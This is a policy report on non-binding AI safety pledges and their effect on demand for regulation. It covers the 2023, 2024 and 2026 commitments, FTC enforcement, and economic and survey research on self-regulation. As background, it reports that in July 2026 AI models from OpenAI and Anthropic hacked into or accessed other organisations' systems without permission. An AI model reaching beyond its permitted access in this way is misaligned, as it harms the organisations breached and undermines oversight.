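# Effects of non-binding AI safety pledges on public debate and policy

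## What AI companies have pledged and what the dispute is about

Non-binding AI safety pledges are public promises by AI companies, made alone or together, to take safety measures that no law requires. For example, a company may promise to test whether a model could help hackers before releasing it, or to hire an outside auditor. The large developers have made several such pledges since 2023, usually with government involvement. They did so at the White House in July 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"). Many large developers have also written their own safety policies.

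Much of the argument about these pledges concerns their effect on politics. When the 2023 commitments came out, Ee and O’Brien (2023) wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation. Three years and several pledges later, people who follow the subject still give opposite answers.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

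On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models more powerful overall than the best in the industry at the time. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities. They also promised to share safety findings with one another, publish more about what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

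One clause concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. The companies pledged to release weights "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the clause gives no guidance on when a company should intend a release. The signatories disagreed about this. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant. The companies also did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release. Read literally, the pledge would allow a company to find something alarming in testing and release the model anyway.

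Eight more companies made similar promises in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*).

The Biden administration presented the commitments as a prelude to law. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and adds that managing the risks will take new laws, oversight and enforcement.

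The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed at the White House. The others were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Their headline goal, to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", commits them to little. A much more specific clause commits each company to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This commitment is weaker because each company sets its own thresholds.

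An AI company sets its own limits in its safety policy, which is itself a kind of pledge. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, the company would grade every frontier model as low, medium, high or critical on several dangers, including cybersecurity, and would release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Microsoft had a Responsible AI Standard. Policies like these are usually more exact than the joint pledges, because one company can settle details that seven or sixteen would never agree on. They are also the easiest to change, because a company can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone, and some have.

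### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord came at the end of a bad summer for the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident. Calls for regulation grew, including from inside the industry.

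The text came largely from one of the companies, Meta. According to reporting by Semafor and Politico, summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea arose when Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before a White House lunch the following week, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chipmaker, gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the wording. Johnson had called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were introducing bills with mandatory safeguards, as Common Dreams reported in *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

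President Trump posted the document on his Truth Social platform, and most of the wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Its core is a set of four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), during training and after release. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also sees to it that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most concrete clause in the document, and it plainly comes out of the summer's break-ins.
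2. **An internal checking team.** A team within the company makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes whatever problems turn up.
3. **An outside auditor.** The company works with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they raise.

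The outside auditor would be the biggest change from ordinary practice. As the Indian newspaper Business Standard pointed out, frontier companies currently do much of their own safety testing, which makes the developer the main judge of its own product. But the auditor would assess only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. None of the four layers has an outsider judge whether a given model is safe enough to release.

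Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names others who attended the meeting but did not sign: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft had signed both the 2023 and the 2024 pledges, so the Accord is narrower than its predecessors in at least that respect. The law firm Crowell & Moring also questioned the Accord's reach in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Accord purports to represent companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models, but a great many deploy them, and it is unclear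 whether those will adopt it.

Stan found no penalties or timeline in the Accord. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and finance, noted that the companies need not publish the results of their audits. Business Standard added that the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. As a result, the public might never learn that a company had failed its audit, and outsiders could not tell whether two companies that passed had taken the same test.

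The gap on timing has since narrowed. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They would also "aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance with the Accord. These target dates are also promises, and each company's own board committee would review its compliance.

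The Accord's signatories cautiously left room for legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed themselves to the four layers whether or not anyone requires them. This is weaker than the official document of 2023, in which the Biden administration said that binding obligations would have to follow. Those present interpreted the Accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and that Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done.

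### Why nobody can enforce a pledge, with one partial exception

When asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". It creates no new legal duty. A law would need an act of Congress or a state legislature, or a regulation under one. A contract would generally need the public to give the companies something in exchange for their promises, and it has given them nothing. If a signatory never appoints its auditor, no official can fine it for breaking the Accord, and a citizen who relied on the promise would have a hard time finding a court to hear the complaint. The promises therefore depend on credibility, the degree to which an audience believes that a company will do what it said.

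The partial exception is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

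Facebook's privacy promises are an example of how this works. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking promises to users about their data. Facebook settled and came under a formal order. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty after the FTC concluded that it had violated the order. This sequence is typical because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it.

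The rule applies to lying about an AI pledge much more than to abandoning one. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models when it has hired no auditor, it has made a false statement of fact, and the FTC could act if the claim mattered to customers. A promise of "robust internal controls" is a harder case because nobody has defined what would make the phrase false. A company that openly announces it is dropping a pledge no longer misleads anyone about what it will do in the future.

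It also depends on the commission's willingness to act, since private citizens cannot sue under Section 5. State attorneys general have similar statutes. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among the bodies that are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. The firm also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials Trump chose to lead his new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal policy to maintain America's lead in AI.

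The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards. Companies that keep this pledge may face more legal risk than those that ignore it. Nobody can sue a company under the Accord for skipping the meetings, but Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

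### Settling, salience and polarisation

Critics were asking for binding rules well before the Accord. After the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the British forerunner of the Seoul meeting, a group of participants wrote an open letter favouring "enforceable regulatory mandates" over voluntary measures, according to Fortune (2024). By July 2026 the labs themselves wanted the government to step in, Fortune (2026) reported. Experts told the magazine that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, whereas a government could hold every company to the same rules. Two weeks before the Accord, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026) that voluntary commitments are a start, but safety needs enforceable standards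 and independent oversight.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was unconvinced by the Accord and called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". KQED reported that venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach (*AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, 2026).

In this report, to say that the Accord settled the dispute means that demand for further action fell lastingly among those who had demanded it. Two quiet weeks after a signing ceremony are too short to show this. Praise from the founders is not evidence of it either, unless some of them had previously been asking for a law.

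Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how important people say it is, whichever side they take. Polarisation can mean either that the opinions of opposing groups move further apart or that the groups grow to dislike each other more. Democrats and Republicans can grow to dislike each other more without changing their views on AI audits. The party gap is the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' support for the same measure, so it reflects only the distance between their opinions.

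These quantities can move separately. Imagine a pollster who interviews the same 1,000 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, shortly before a pledge and again a year later. The numbers are invented:

| | Before the pledge | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who support an AI safety law | 75% | 85% |
| Republicans who support it | 65% | 55% |
| Everyone who supports it | 70% | 70% |
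| Everyone who calls the issue very important | 20% | 40% |
| Party gap | 10 points | 30 points |

Total support for a law stayed at 70%, but salience doubled and the party gap tripled, so the flat total does not show that the pledge had no effect. The number of Republican supporters fell from 325 to 275, which means at least 50 Republicans who used to want a law no longer do, and at least as many Democrats who didn't want one now do. Perhaps the pledge satisfied those Republicans, or perhaps they followed their party's leaders; the table doesn't show which. The pollster interviewed the same people each time. With a fresh sample each time, which most pollsters use, even the minimum of 50 would be only an estimate.

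With these terms the competing views are short to state:

- Pledges quiet the demand for law, because voters and legislators come to believe that somebody is already dealing with the problem.
- Pledges draw attention to the problem and prepare the way for law, because they put it on the public agenda and give legislators measures that companies have already accepted.
- Pledges harden both sides, because one camp takes them as proof that law is unnecessary and the other as proof that the companies are dodging it.

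These could all be true of different people, since the same pledge might satisfy a busy legislator, alert a journalist and anger an activist.

The fourth possibility is that the Accord might reach almost nobody. Most people do not read one-page accords, and public opinion about AI may move for reasons that have little to do with them. The Accord's own effect is also hard to isolate, because other news could have changed people's minds that week. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

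## The view that pledges quiet the demand for law

Both supporters and critics of self-regulation tend to expect that once an industry starts to restrain itself, some people who wanted a law will stop asking for one. They disagree about whether the public is better off as a result. "Forestalling" here means reducing the demand for law through self-regulation. Political scientists more often write that private regulation "preempts" public regulation, but American lawyers also use "preemption" for federal law overriding state law.

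Supporters of self-regulation point out that laws take work and money. Someone must draft the law, a legislature must pass it, and often a new office must hire staff and look for violators. Companies may still find a way around it. The economists Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, recall that San Francisco in 2010 stopped restaurants from giving away toys with meals that failed nutritional standards. McDonald's kept the toy and charged ten cents for it. If AI companies would hire outside auditors without a law, supporters argue, the public gets the auditors sooner and without paying for an agency. On this view, people who then lose interest in a law are right that it has less left to do.

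Critics argue that a company facing a strict rule will happily adopt a weak one if the strict one then goes away. Even if the company keeps its promise to the letter, the public ends up with less safety than the law would have given it.

### How a modest promise can end a campaign

In their economic analysis, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that a polluting firm can avoid a campaign for regulation by cleaning up just enough that the further improvement from a law isn't worth fighting for. Ordinary people have to raise money, organise and lobby to get a law passed, so they will do it only if the law is worth more to them than the effort.

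Maxwell and colleagues compare this to an established company keeping a competitor out of its market. The company normally does this by worsening the competitor's prospects, for example by building so much capacity that a new factory would lose money. Here the potential newcomer is the public, which is deciding whether to enter politics, and the company keeps the public out by making it better off.

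An illustration with invented numbers shows how far a promise has to go. Suppose an AI safety law would require 50 units of safety, and that it would be worth 100 to the public if the companies did nothing on their own. Each unit of voluntary safety lowers the gain from the law by 2, since the law would then add less. Campaigning costs 60. If the companies provide x units themselves, the campaign is worth running only if

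100 − 2x > 60,

which means only if x is below 20. At 20 units the law would add 60 and the campaign would cost 60, so the public gives up. The industry has supplied 20 units where the law would have required 50.

Supporters and critics of pledges can both cite this result. The public gets 2 × 20 = 40 from the voluntary safety. If it had fought for the law and won, it would have gained 100 and spent 60, which also leaves 40. So the public has lost nothing, and the companies have saved 30 units. An earlier working version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* makes the general claim that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, once the cost of influencing policy is counted. But the industry can raise that cost. If its lobbyists push the cost of a campaign from 60 to 80, then 10 units of voluntary safety are enough to prevent one, and the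 public's gain falls from 40 to 20.

So far the public has believed every word. Suppose that it believes only half of what the companies promise. Each promised unit now lowers the perceived gain from a law by 1 instead of 2, and the companies need to promise 40 units. In general they need 20 units divided by the share of the promise that people believe:

| Share of the promise that the public believes | Units needed to end the campaign | Units the industry saves compared with the law |
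|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 40% | 50 | 0 |

At 40%, the industry gains nothing by forestalling a law. A distrusted industry has to offer more to reduce demand for a law by the same amount, which is a problem for AI companies.

This calculation assumes that the companies will deliver the units they promise. A company that doesn't plan to deliver can promise 50 as easily as 20, and an audience that knows this has good reason to believe less. Too much trust also does harm, in this case to the public. If everyone trusts a promise of 20 units and the companies deliver 5, the campaign still ends, and the public gets 10 instead of 40.

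The illustration also assumes that campaigns always win. If a campaign would win only half the time, its expected gain is at most 50, less than the 60 it costs, so nobody campaigns even when the companies promise nothing. When an industry makes a pledge and no campaign follows, the pledge may therefore not be the reason, since there might have been no campaign without it.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) makes a related point about agreements in which a government gives firms good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier writers had treated these agreements as a cheap and superior way to head off a threatened regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made environmental taxes infeasible. The Accord could easily be such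 an agreement, since the Speaker of the House favoured voluntary commitments before anyone had signed it. If Congress passes no AI safety law, the Accord may have prevented one, or there may never have been enough votes to pass one.

Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less. This supports the theory's claim that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law. The study doesn't show whether that restraint then reduces people's demand for the law, which is the part at issue for AI pledges.

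Firms also have other motives. In their study of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) mention avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. They also mention that a firm may cut pollution to bring about a tighter standard, rather than forestall one, because the standard will cost its rivals more than itself. An AI company with good internal controls might likewise want a law that forces everyone else to build them. A company's pledge is therefore poor evidence that it hoped to avoid regulation.

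### Why a regulator might wait

In the illustration, the public weighs a single promise once. The published version of Egorov and Harstad's paper (2017) models events over time, which produces a different kind of lull in the demand for law.

Their simplest game has a firm and a regulator. The firm would prefer to carry on as before. The regulator wants the firm to change, preferably unprompted, because public regulation adds monitoring and paperwork for both. Either can act at any moment, and the game ends when one of them does. If the firm looks likely to change soon, the regulator does better to wait. But if the regulator is going to wait, the firm has no reason to change. In the only stable outcome, each has some constant chance of acting at any moment, so neither can predict the other's timing.

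Egorov and Harstad derive those chances. The firm regulates itself at the rate r(s − q)/q, and the regulator steps in at the rate rc/k. Both discount the future at the rate r. The regulator gains s when the firm regulates itself and bears an extra cost q if it regulates publicly instead. Self-regulation costs the firm c, and rules imposed by the regulator cost it an extra k. The average wait until either acts is one divided by the sum of the two rates.

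In an invented example, r is 5% a year, c equals k, and s is four times q. The firm then acts at a rate of 0.15 a year and the regulator at 0.05, so one of them acts after five years on average, with a one-in-four chance that it is the regulator. If the regulator's extra cost doubles, so that s is only twice q, the firm's rate drops to 0.05, the average wait grows to ten years, and the chance that the regulator acts first rises to one in two. Egorov and Harstad call it perverse that regulation becomes more likely when it is more expensive. This happens because a firm facing a reluctant regulator can take longer to act.

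Without the option of self-regulation, the regulator in this model would act immediately, as long as the benefits exceeded the costs. The regulator delays only because the firm might clean up on its own, and nobody's wish for regulation weakens in the meantime. A legislator who votes against an AI bill this winter because the companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December may be in the same position, still wanting the safety but waiting to see whether the companies provide it without a law. In the sense defined earlier, the dispute is postponed, and it could return at full strength if the companies don't hire the auditors.

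The prediction is less welcome to campaigners when the model includes an activist group that can organise boycotts. A boycott costs both sides money, and each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up. Without a regulator, firms sometimes give in. In 1995 Greenpeace occupied the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility that Shell planned to sink. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and Shell gave way after two months. With a regulator, the firm regulates itself at the same rate whether or not there is a boycott, and activists boycott because public regulation is more likely while the boycott lasts. Nestlé fits this pattern. Years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula produced no credible voluntary action, but governments intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned the company's promotions of breast-milk substitutes.

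The model gives a rather thin account of why an official would respond to a boycott. Egorov and Harstad deliberately assume that the regulator doesn't care about the boycott itself. Regulation speeds up because the equilibrium requires activists to be willing to keep paying for the campaign, and otherwise they would have no reason to. The mathematics is consistent, but a real official would presumably need a more personal reason to act, such as bad press.

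Still, the comparison across regimes partly supports the critics. Egorov and Harstad conclude in the 2017 version that when a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to avoid public regulation, and that this kind of private politics (campaigns and self-regulation outside the state) benefits firms and harms activists. The delay harms activists even though self-regulation in the model is real, costs less and delivers everything they want once it arrives.

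AI pledges are weaker than the self-regulation in this model, where a firm that regulates itself can never reverse that decision and the regulator gets the full benefit immediately. An AI company can rewrite its safety policy, and signing an accord does not put safeguards in place. Egorov and Harstad note that if a firm could not credibly promise to regulate itself, the regulator would step in at once whenever regulation was worth its cost. By that logic, a pledge that no legislator believes would not delay regulation.

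### Reassurance without any safety

The economists assume that people compare what they have with what a law would add. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman doubted that politics usually works this way.

Edelman wanted to explain why groups with a stake in business regulation so often fall quiet. He wrote about "quiescence" rather than "apathy" because quiescence, unlike a state of mind, can be observed. A group might be quiescent because it has no interest in the matter, either from indifference or because it has concluded that nothing will change, or because it is satisfied. Some people are satisfied by resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, and others by symbols suggesting that somebody has suppressed a threat to them. Edelman thought symbols were more central to politics than his colleagues recognised.

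This would let an industry forestall a law with much less safety than the economists' account requires. In the illustration above, the companies had to supply 20 units of safety before the campaign ended. If the public mainly wants to feel that someone has dealt with the danger, a ceremony might end the campaign without the companies supplying any. Under the economists' account, a big promise should also lower support for a law more than a small one, whereas if people want reassurance, the size of the promise should hardly matter as long as it sounds responsible.

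Critics of voluntary pledges should be careful when citing Edelman, because his examples were mostly laws. He drew on studies that found regulatory statutes often failed to deliver what they promised. A weak AI safety act could reassure people as much as a voluntary accord, and perhaps more, because it would be law. On his account, then, replacing a pledge with a statute doesn't guarantee the public anything beyond symbolic reassurance.

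Edelman returned to this theme in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), which examines how government actions shape what the public believes. This is more relevant to the Accord, which had a president's signature and a White House lunch, than to an ordinary company safety policy published on a web page. In *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* (1975), he argued that a low-status group becomes quiescent when language and gestures present it as a joint participant in policy making. This idea fits the Accord less well because no campaigners took part in it. It would apply better to an AI company that gave its critics seats on an advisory panel.

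Edelman's theory is hard to test on historical cases because almost any quiet period could be taken as evidence that the public had been reassured. Experiments can test it better because a researcher can change the size of a promise and hold everything else constant.

### What people answered when firms offered to do it themselves

The main experiments are in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked three groups that often demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) how they would react if firms took voluntary steps. None of the experiments concerned AI.

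The questions covered six issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, a class of insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging, and wind turbines that kill birds. Malhotra and colleagues give the wording in the *Supporting Information* (2018) to their article. On tuna, respondents read an argument for and an argument against a government ban on sales, then said whether they wanted the ban. Next they were asked to suppose that tuna fishing companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in 20% of the waters where bluefin live, or 40% for some respondents, and they answered the question about the ban again. Half of the respondents were first asked to suppose that all the companies had agreed, and the rest that only half of the companies had. Everyone then answered a third time, with a different share of companies taking part.

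Malhotra and colleagues varied the size of the programme and the share of the industry that joined. The modest programmes involved little change. On cars, the proposed law would have required 60 miles per gallon from every new car by 2020, and the modest promise was 40. Existing federal rules were already heading for an average of 38 to 39 across cars and light trucks. On insecticides, the manufacturers' modest offer was free training for farmers, which the researchers themselves considered only slightly beyond the status quo.

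They recruited 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, including members, donors and people who had signed up for political action alerts. Another 1,722 had signed an online petition on climate change. The general public sample had 1,708 adults. Two samples of officials, 923 people in 2015 and 608 in 2016, included legislators, mayors, council members and their staff. They scored answers from 0 to 100, so the effects below are in points of average support. Malhotra and colleagues report that using the percentage of supporters instead would not have changed their conclusions.

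The cleanest figures come from each person's first issue and first programme, before any comparison with another programme was possible:

| Fall in average support for regulation | All firms, strong programme | All firms, modest programme | Half the firms, strong programme | Half the firms, modest programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 19 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Petition signers | 21 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
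| Government officials (2015) | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Public support for regulation followed the same pattern. It fell more when the whole industry joined a programme than when half did, and whether the programme was strong or modest made no difference.

Support for the ban fell most among the activists. This is surprising, because people who donate to a conservation group seem likely to be the hardest to satisfy with a voluntary scheme, and officials the easiest. Perhaps the activists' support had more room to fall, since more of them would have wanted the ban to begin with. Even so, a drop of 17 points is large for a modest programme, and these are the people who would have campaigned for the ban.

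The results on the size of the promise partly support the economists and partly support Edelman. Among petition signers, support for a law fell 21 points with a strong programme and 13 with a modest one, as it should if they were working out what a law would still add. Audubon affiliates distinguished less between the two. Officials and the general public distinguished little or not at all, which looks more like symbolic reassurance. Another explanation is that most people have no idea whether closing 20% of the tuna's waters is a lot or a little, and anyone who read only one version had nothing to compare it with. Similarly, few voters could say whether "robust internal controls" in an AI pledge is a large concession or a description of what companies were doing already.

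The share of firms mattered much more than the size of the programme, and the second experiment on officials shows how much. Malhotra and colleagues set participation at five levels:

| Share of firms taking part | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the percentage of officials who supported regulation (percentage points) | −2 | +1 | −3 | −6 | −11 |
| Change in average support, first issue and first programme only (points out of 100) | −5 | −3 | −4 | −8 | −15 |

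Raising participation from 95% to 100% of firms nearly doubled the effect on each measure. In an industry of twenty firms, a single holdout seems to deprive the other nineteen of a good part of the political benefit. This is probably because a law's particular advantage is that it binds every firm, and that advantage disappears only when every firm has already joined the pledge.

In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw this response "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". Their published article says more mildly that the effects were strongest when all companies joined, which fits the numbers better. Audubon affiliates who had already read about a scheme that included every company barely lowered their support for regulation when they read about one that included half. Those who read about the half-industry scheme first lowered their support by 3 to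 6 points across the three issues each considered. An incomplete pledge looks worse when people can compare it with a complete one, which most people never see outside a survey.

The results call for caution because only about 9% of the officials who received the first survey completed it, and about 6% completed the second. In both samples, at least three quarters of respondents worked in local government. Only about a hundred federal officials and staff took part in the first survey and fewer than forty in the second, which is a small basis for predicting what Congress would do. However, at least in the first sample, the effects did not vary much by level of government.

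Another worry is that asking people the same question twice invites them to change their answer. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in March 2018 with two further experiments, of about 2,000 people each, in which some respondents never saw the opening question. The effects were about the same size, which suggests that repeating the question did not cause them.

### From tuna to AI

How well these results apply to AI depends on how closely an AI pledge resembles the programmes that respondents read about. The Accord fails the participation test because Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai are not part of it. No AI pledge so far has covered every developer of advanced models, and new developers can appear faster than new tuna fleets.

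But the question in the experiments told respondents that all the companies had joined, so they didn't have to work it out themselves. A newspaper reader who sees the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI on one stage may well conclude that this is the whole industry, and the Accord might then affect that reader like a programme every company had joined. For a congressional aide who knows which companies were missing, the effect would be closer to that in the 75% column of the table, which was 3 or 4 points among officials.

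A bigger problem is whether people believe the pledge. The survey questions asked people to suppose that the firms had agreed and then asked what the government should do "if all tuna fishing companies take these steps". In the terms of the illustration, the researchers came close to setting credibility at 100%. AI companies have to earn that credibility, and American polls show low trust in them. Their pledges are also harder to check. Anyone with a car and a tank of petrol can test a promise about miles per gallon, but the companies that signed the Accord need not publish their audit results. The experimental effects are therefore better read as an estimate of what a pledge could do if people believed it than of what the Accord did.

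In conservation, half a programme saves roughly half the fish, so each voluntary step leaves less for a law to achieve. Some people who want AI legislation, however, fear a catastrophe that any one careless company could cause. If five companies install good controls and a sixth does not, a law that binds the sixth is worth about as much as before. In the illustration, the 2 that each voluntary unit takes off the value of the law would shrink towards zero, and no affordable promise would end the campaign. This argument probably applies to only some campaigners, since a person who mostly worries about fraud or faked images could reasonably feel that each additional company helps.

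Respondents also read no criticism of the voluntary programme, although the opening question had given both sides of the argument about the ban. The Accord, by contrast, was attacked by Senator Warren and others. Respondents answered within the same survey, probably minutes after reading about the programme, so the results don't show whether the fall in support would have lasted a month or settled the dispute.

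Some of these differences could make real pledges more effective than the hypothetical ones. The tuna companies in the question acted alone, whereas the Accord had the government's backing, which Edelman would have expected to reassure people who trust the government. A real pledge might also dissuade officials from regulating more easily than one in a survey, because voting for a regulation takes time and loses them political allies, which answering a survey question doesn't. Officials who are looking for a reason not to legislate may need very little reassurance.

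These experiments do not provide an estimate for AI. They make it credible that an industry-wide promise, if people believe it, can lower demand for a much stricter law by roughly 10 to 20 points in the short run, including among activists. I would guess that an incomplete promise that people doubt lowers it by a few points at most among those who follow the subject. Other experiments on private regulation, by the legal scholars David Dana and Janice Nadler, point in a different direction. Surveys of this kind also introduce the issue to every respondent before mentioning the voluntary programme, so they cannot measure the attention a pledge might bring to a problem people had barely heard of.

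## The view that pledges draw attention and prepare the way for law

Outside a survey, people may first learn of a problem from a voluntary programme. For example, someone who had never considered that an AI model might break into another company's computers could learn from the Accord that six executives thought this worth promising to prevent. People who expect pledges to lead to law say that pledges draw attention to a problem in this way and also make a law easier to argue for, write and pass.

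### How a promise could lead to a law

A company that promises to fix a problem admits that the problem exists. Without that admission, an industry can argue for years that a danger is imaginary, and legislators without technical staff may struggle to answer. The admission is persuasive because the industry had good reasons not to make it. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a research project that is partly about whether a major energy company's public recognition of climate change makes its customers and shareholders more willing to accept climate change as a fact and to support a law about it. AI companies probably have less to concede, since some of their leaders were asking for regulation before they signed the Accord.

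A pledge also gives campaigners and legislators a written text to work from. Campaigners can ask each signatory whether it has hired the auditor it promised, and legislators can start a bill from measures that the companies have already accepted, which lobbyists then have trouble calling extreme. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, gives a recent example. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. The order is voluntary and explicitly forbids mandatory licensing, but Liu reports that people working on AI policy immediately called on Congress to make the reviews compulsory. A vague text is much less useful to campaigners and legislators, because nobody can show that a company has broken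 it.

Companies that keep a pledge also show that the measure is feasible, and they start paying for it. Suppose, for illustration, an outside audit costs $10 million a year. A law requiring audits would cost nothing extra to a company that already buys them, but a rival that doesn't would lose a $10 million advantage. The first company no longer has a reason to oppose the law and may even lobby for it.

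American pork producers have behaved roughly this way. Perishable News' *Crate-Free Meat Companies & Hog Farmers Mobilize to Defend California’s Proposition 12* (2024) describes a coalition, including the meat companies Niman Ranch and True Story Foods, that went to Washington to defend animal welfare laws in California and Massachusetts. A proposed federal act threatened to reverse those laws, and farmers who had invested in compliance stood to lose money. The case shows that companies that have paid to meet a standard can become its defenders, but because the laws already existed, it doesn't show that keeping a voluntary promise makes a company ask for a new law.

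AI companies are unlikely to support laws that require much more than what they already do. A company whose auditor checks that its controls are "operating as intended" might welcome a law that requires every developer to hire such an auditor. The same company could strongly oppose a law that lets the auditor stop a release. When pledges become law through company support, the result therefore tends to be the law that the companies find easiest to accept.

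Pledges can also draw attention to an issue and prepare the way for a law that works against them, because businesses that lose from a pledge can lobby too. The Spokesman-Review's *Walmart, Kroger promised to switch to cage-free eggs* reports that after a wave of cage-free pledges from companies including McDonald's and Walmart, legislators in Iowa, the largest egg-producing state, passed a bill in 2018 that would require many stores to stock eggs from caged hens. The bill was meant to stop retailers from phasing those eggs out.

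### The worked example with a cheaper campaign

The worked example in the previous section needs only one change to express this view. There, 20 units of voluntary safety ended the campaign for a law. Now suppose that the pledge also cuts the cost of campaigning from 60 to 40, because campaigners no longer have to prove that the danger exists or invent the measures. The campaign is worth running as long as

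100 − 2x > 40,

which means as long as x is below 30. A pledge of 20 units would no longer be enough, because the law would still add 60 and the campaign would cost only 40.

| | Campaign costs 60 | Campaign costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed to end the campaign, if everyone believes the pledge | 20 | 30 |
| Units the industry saves compared with the law | 30 | 20 |
| What the public gains from the voluntary safety | 40 | 60 |
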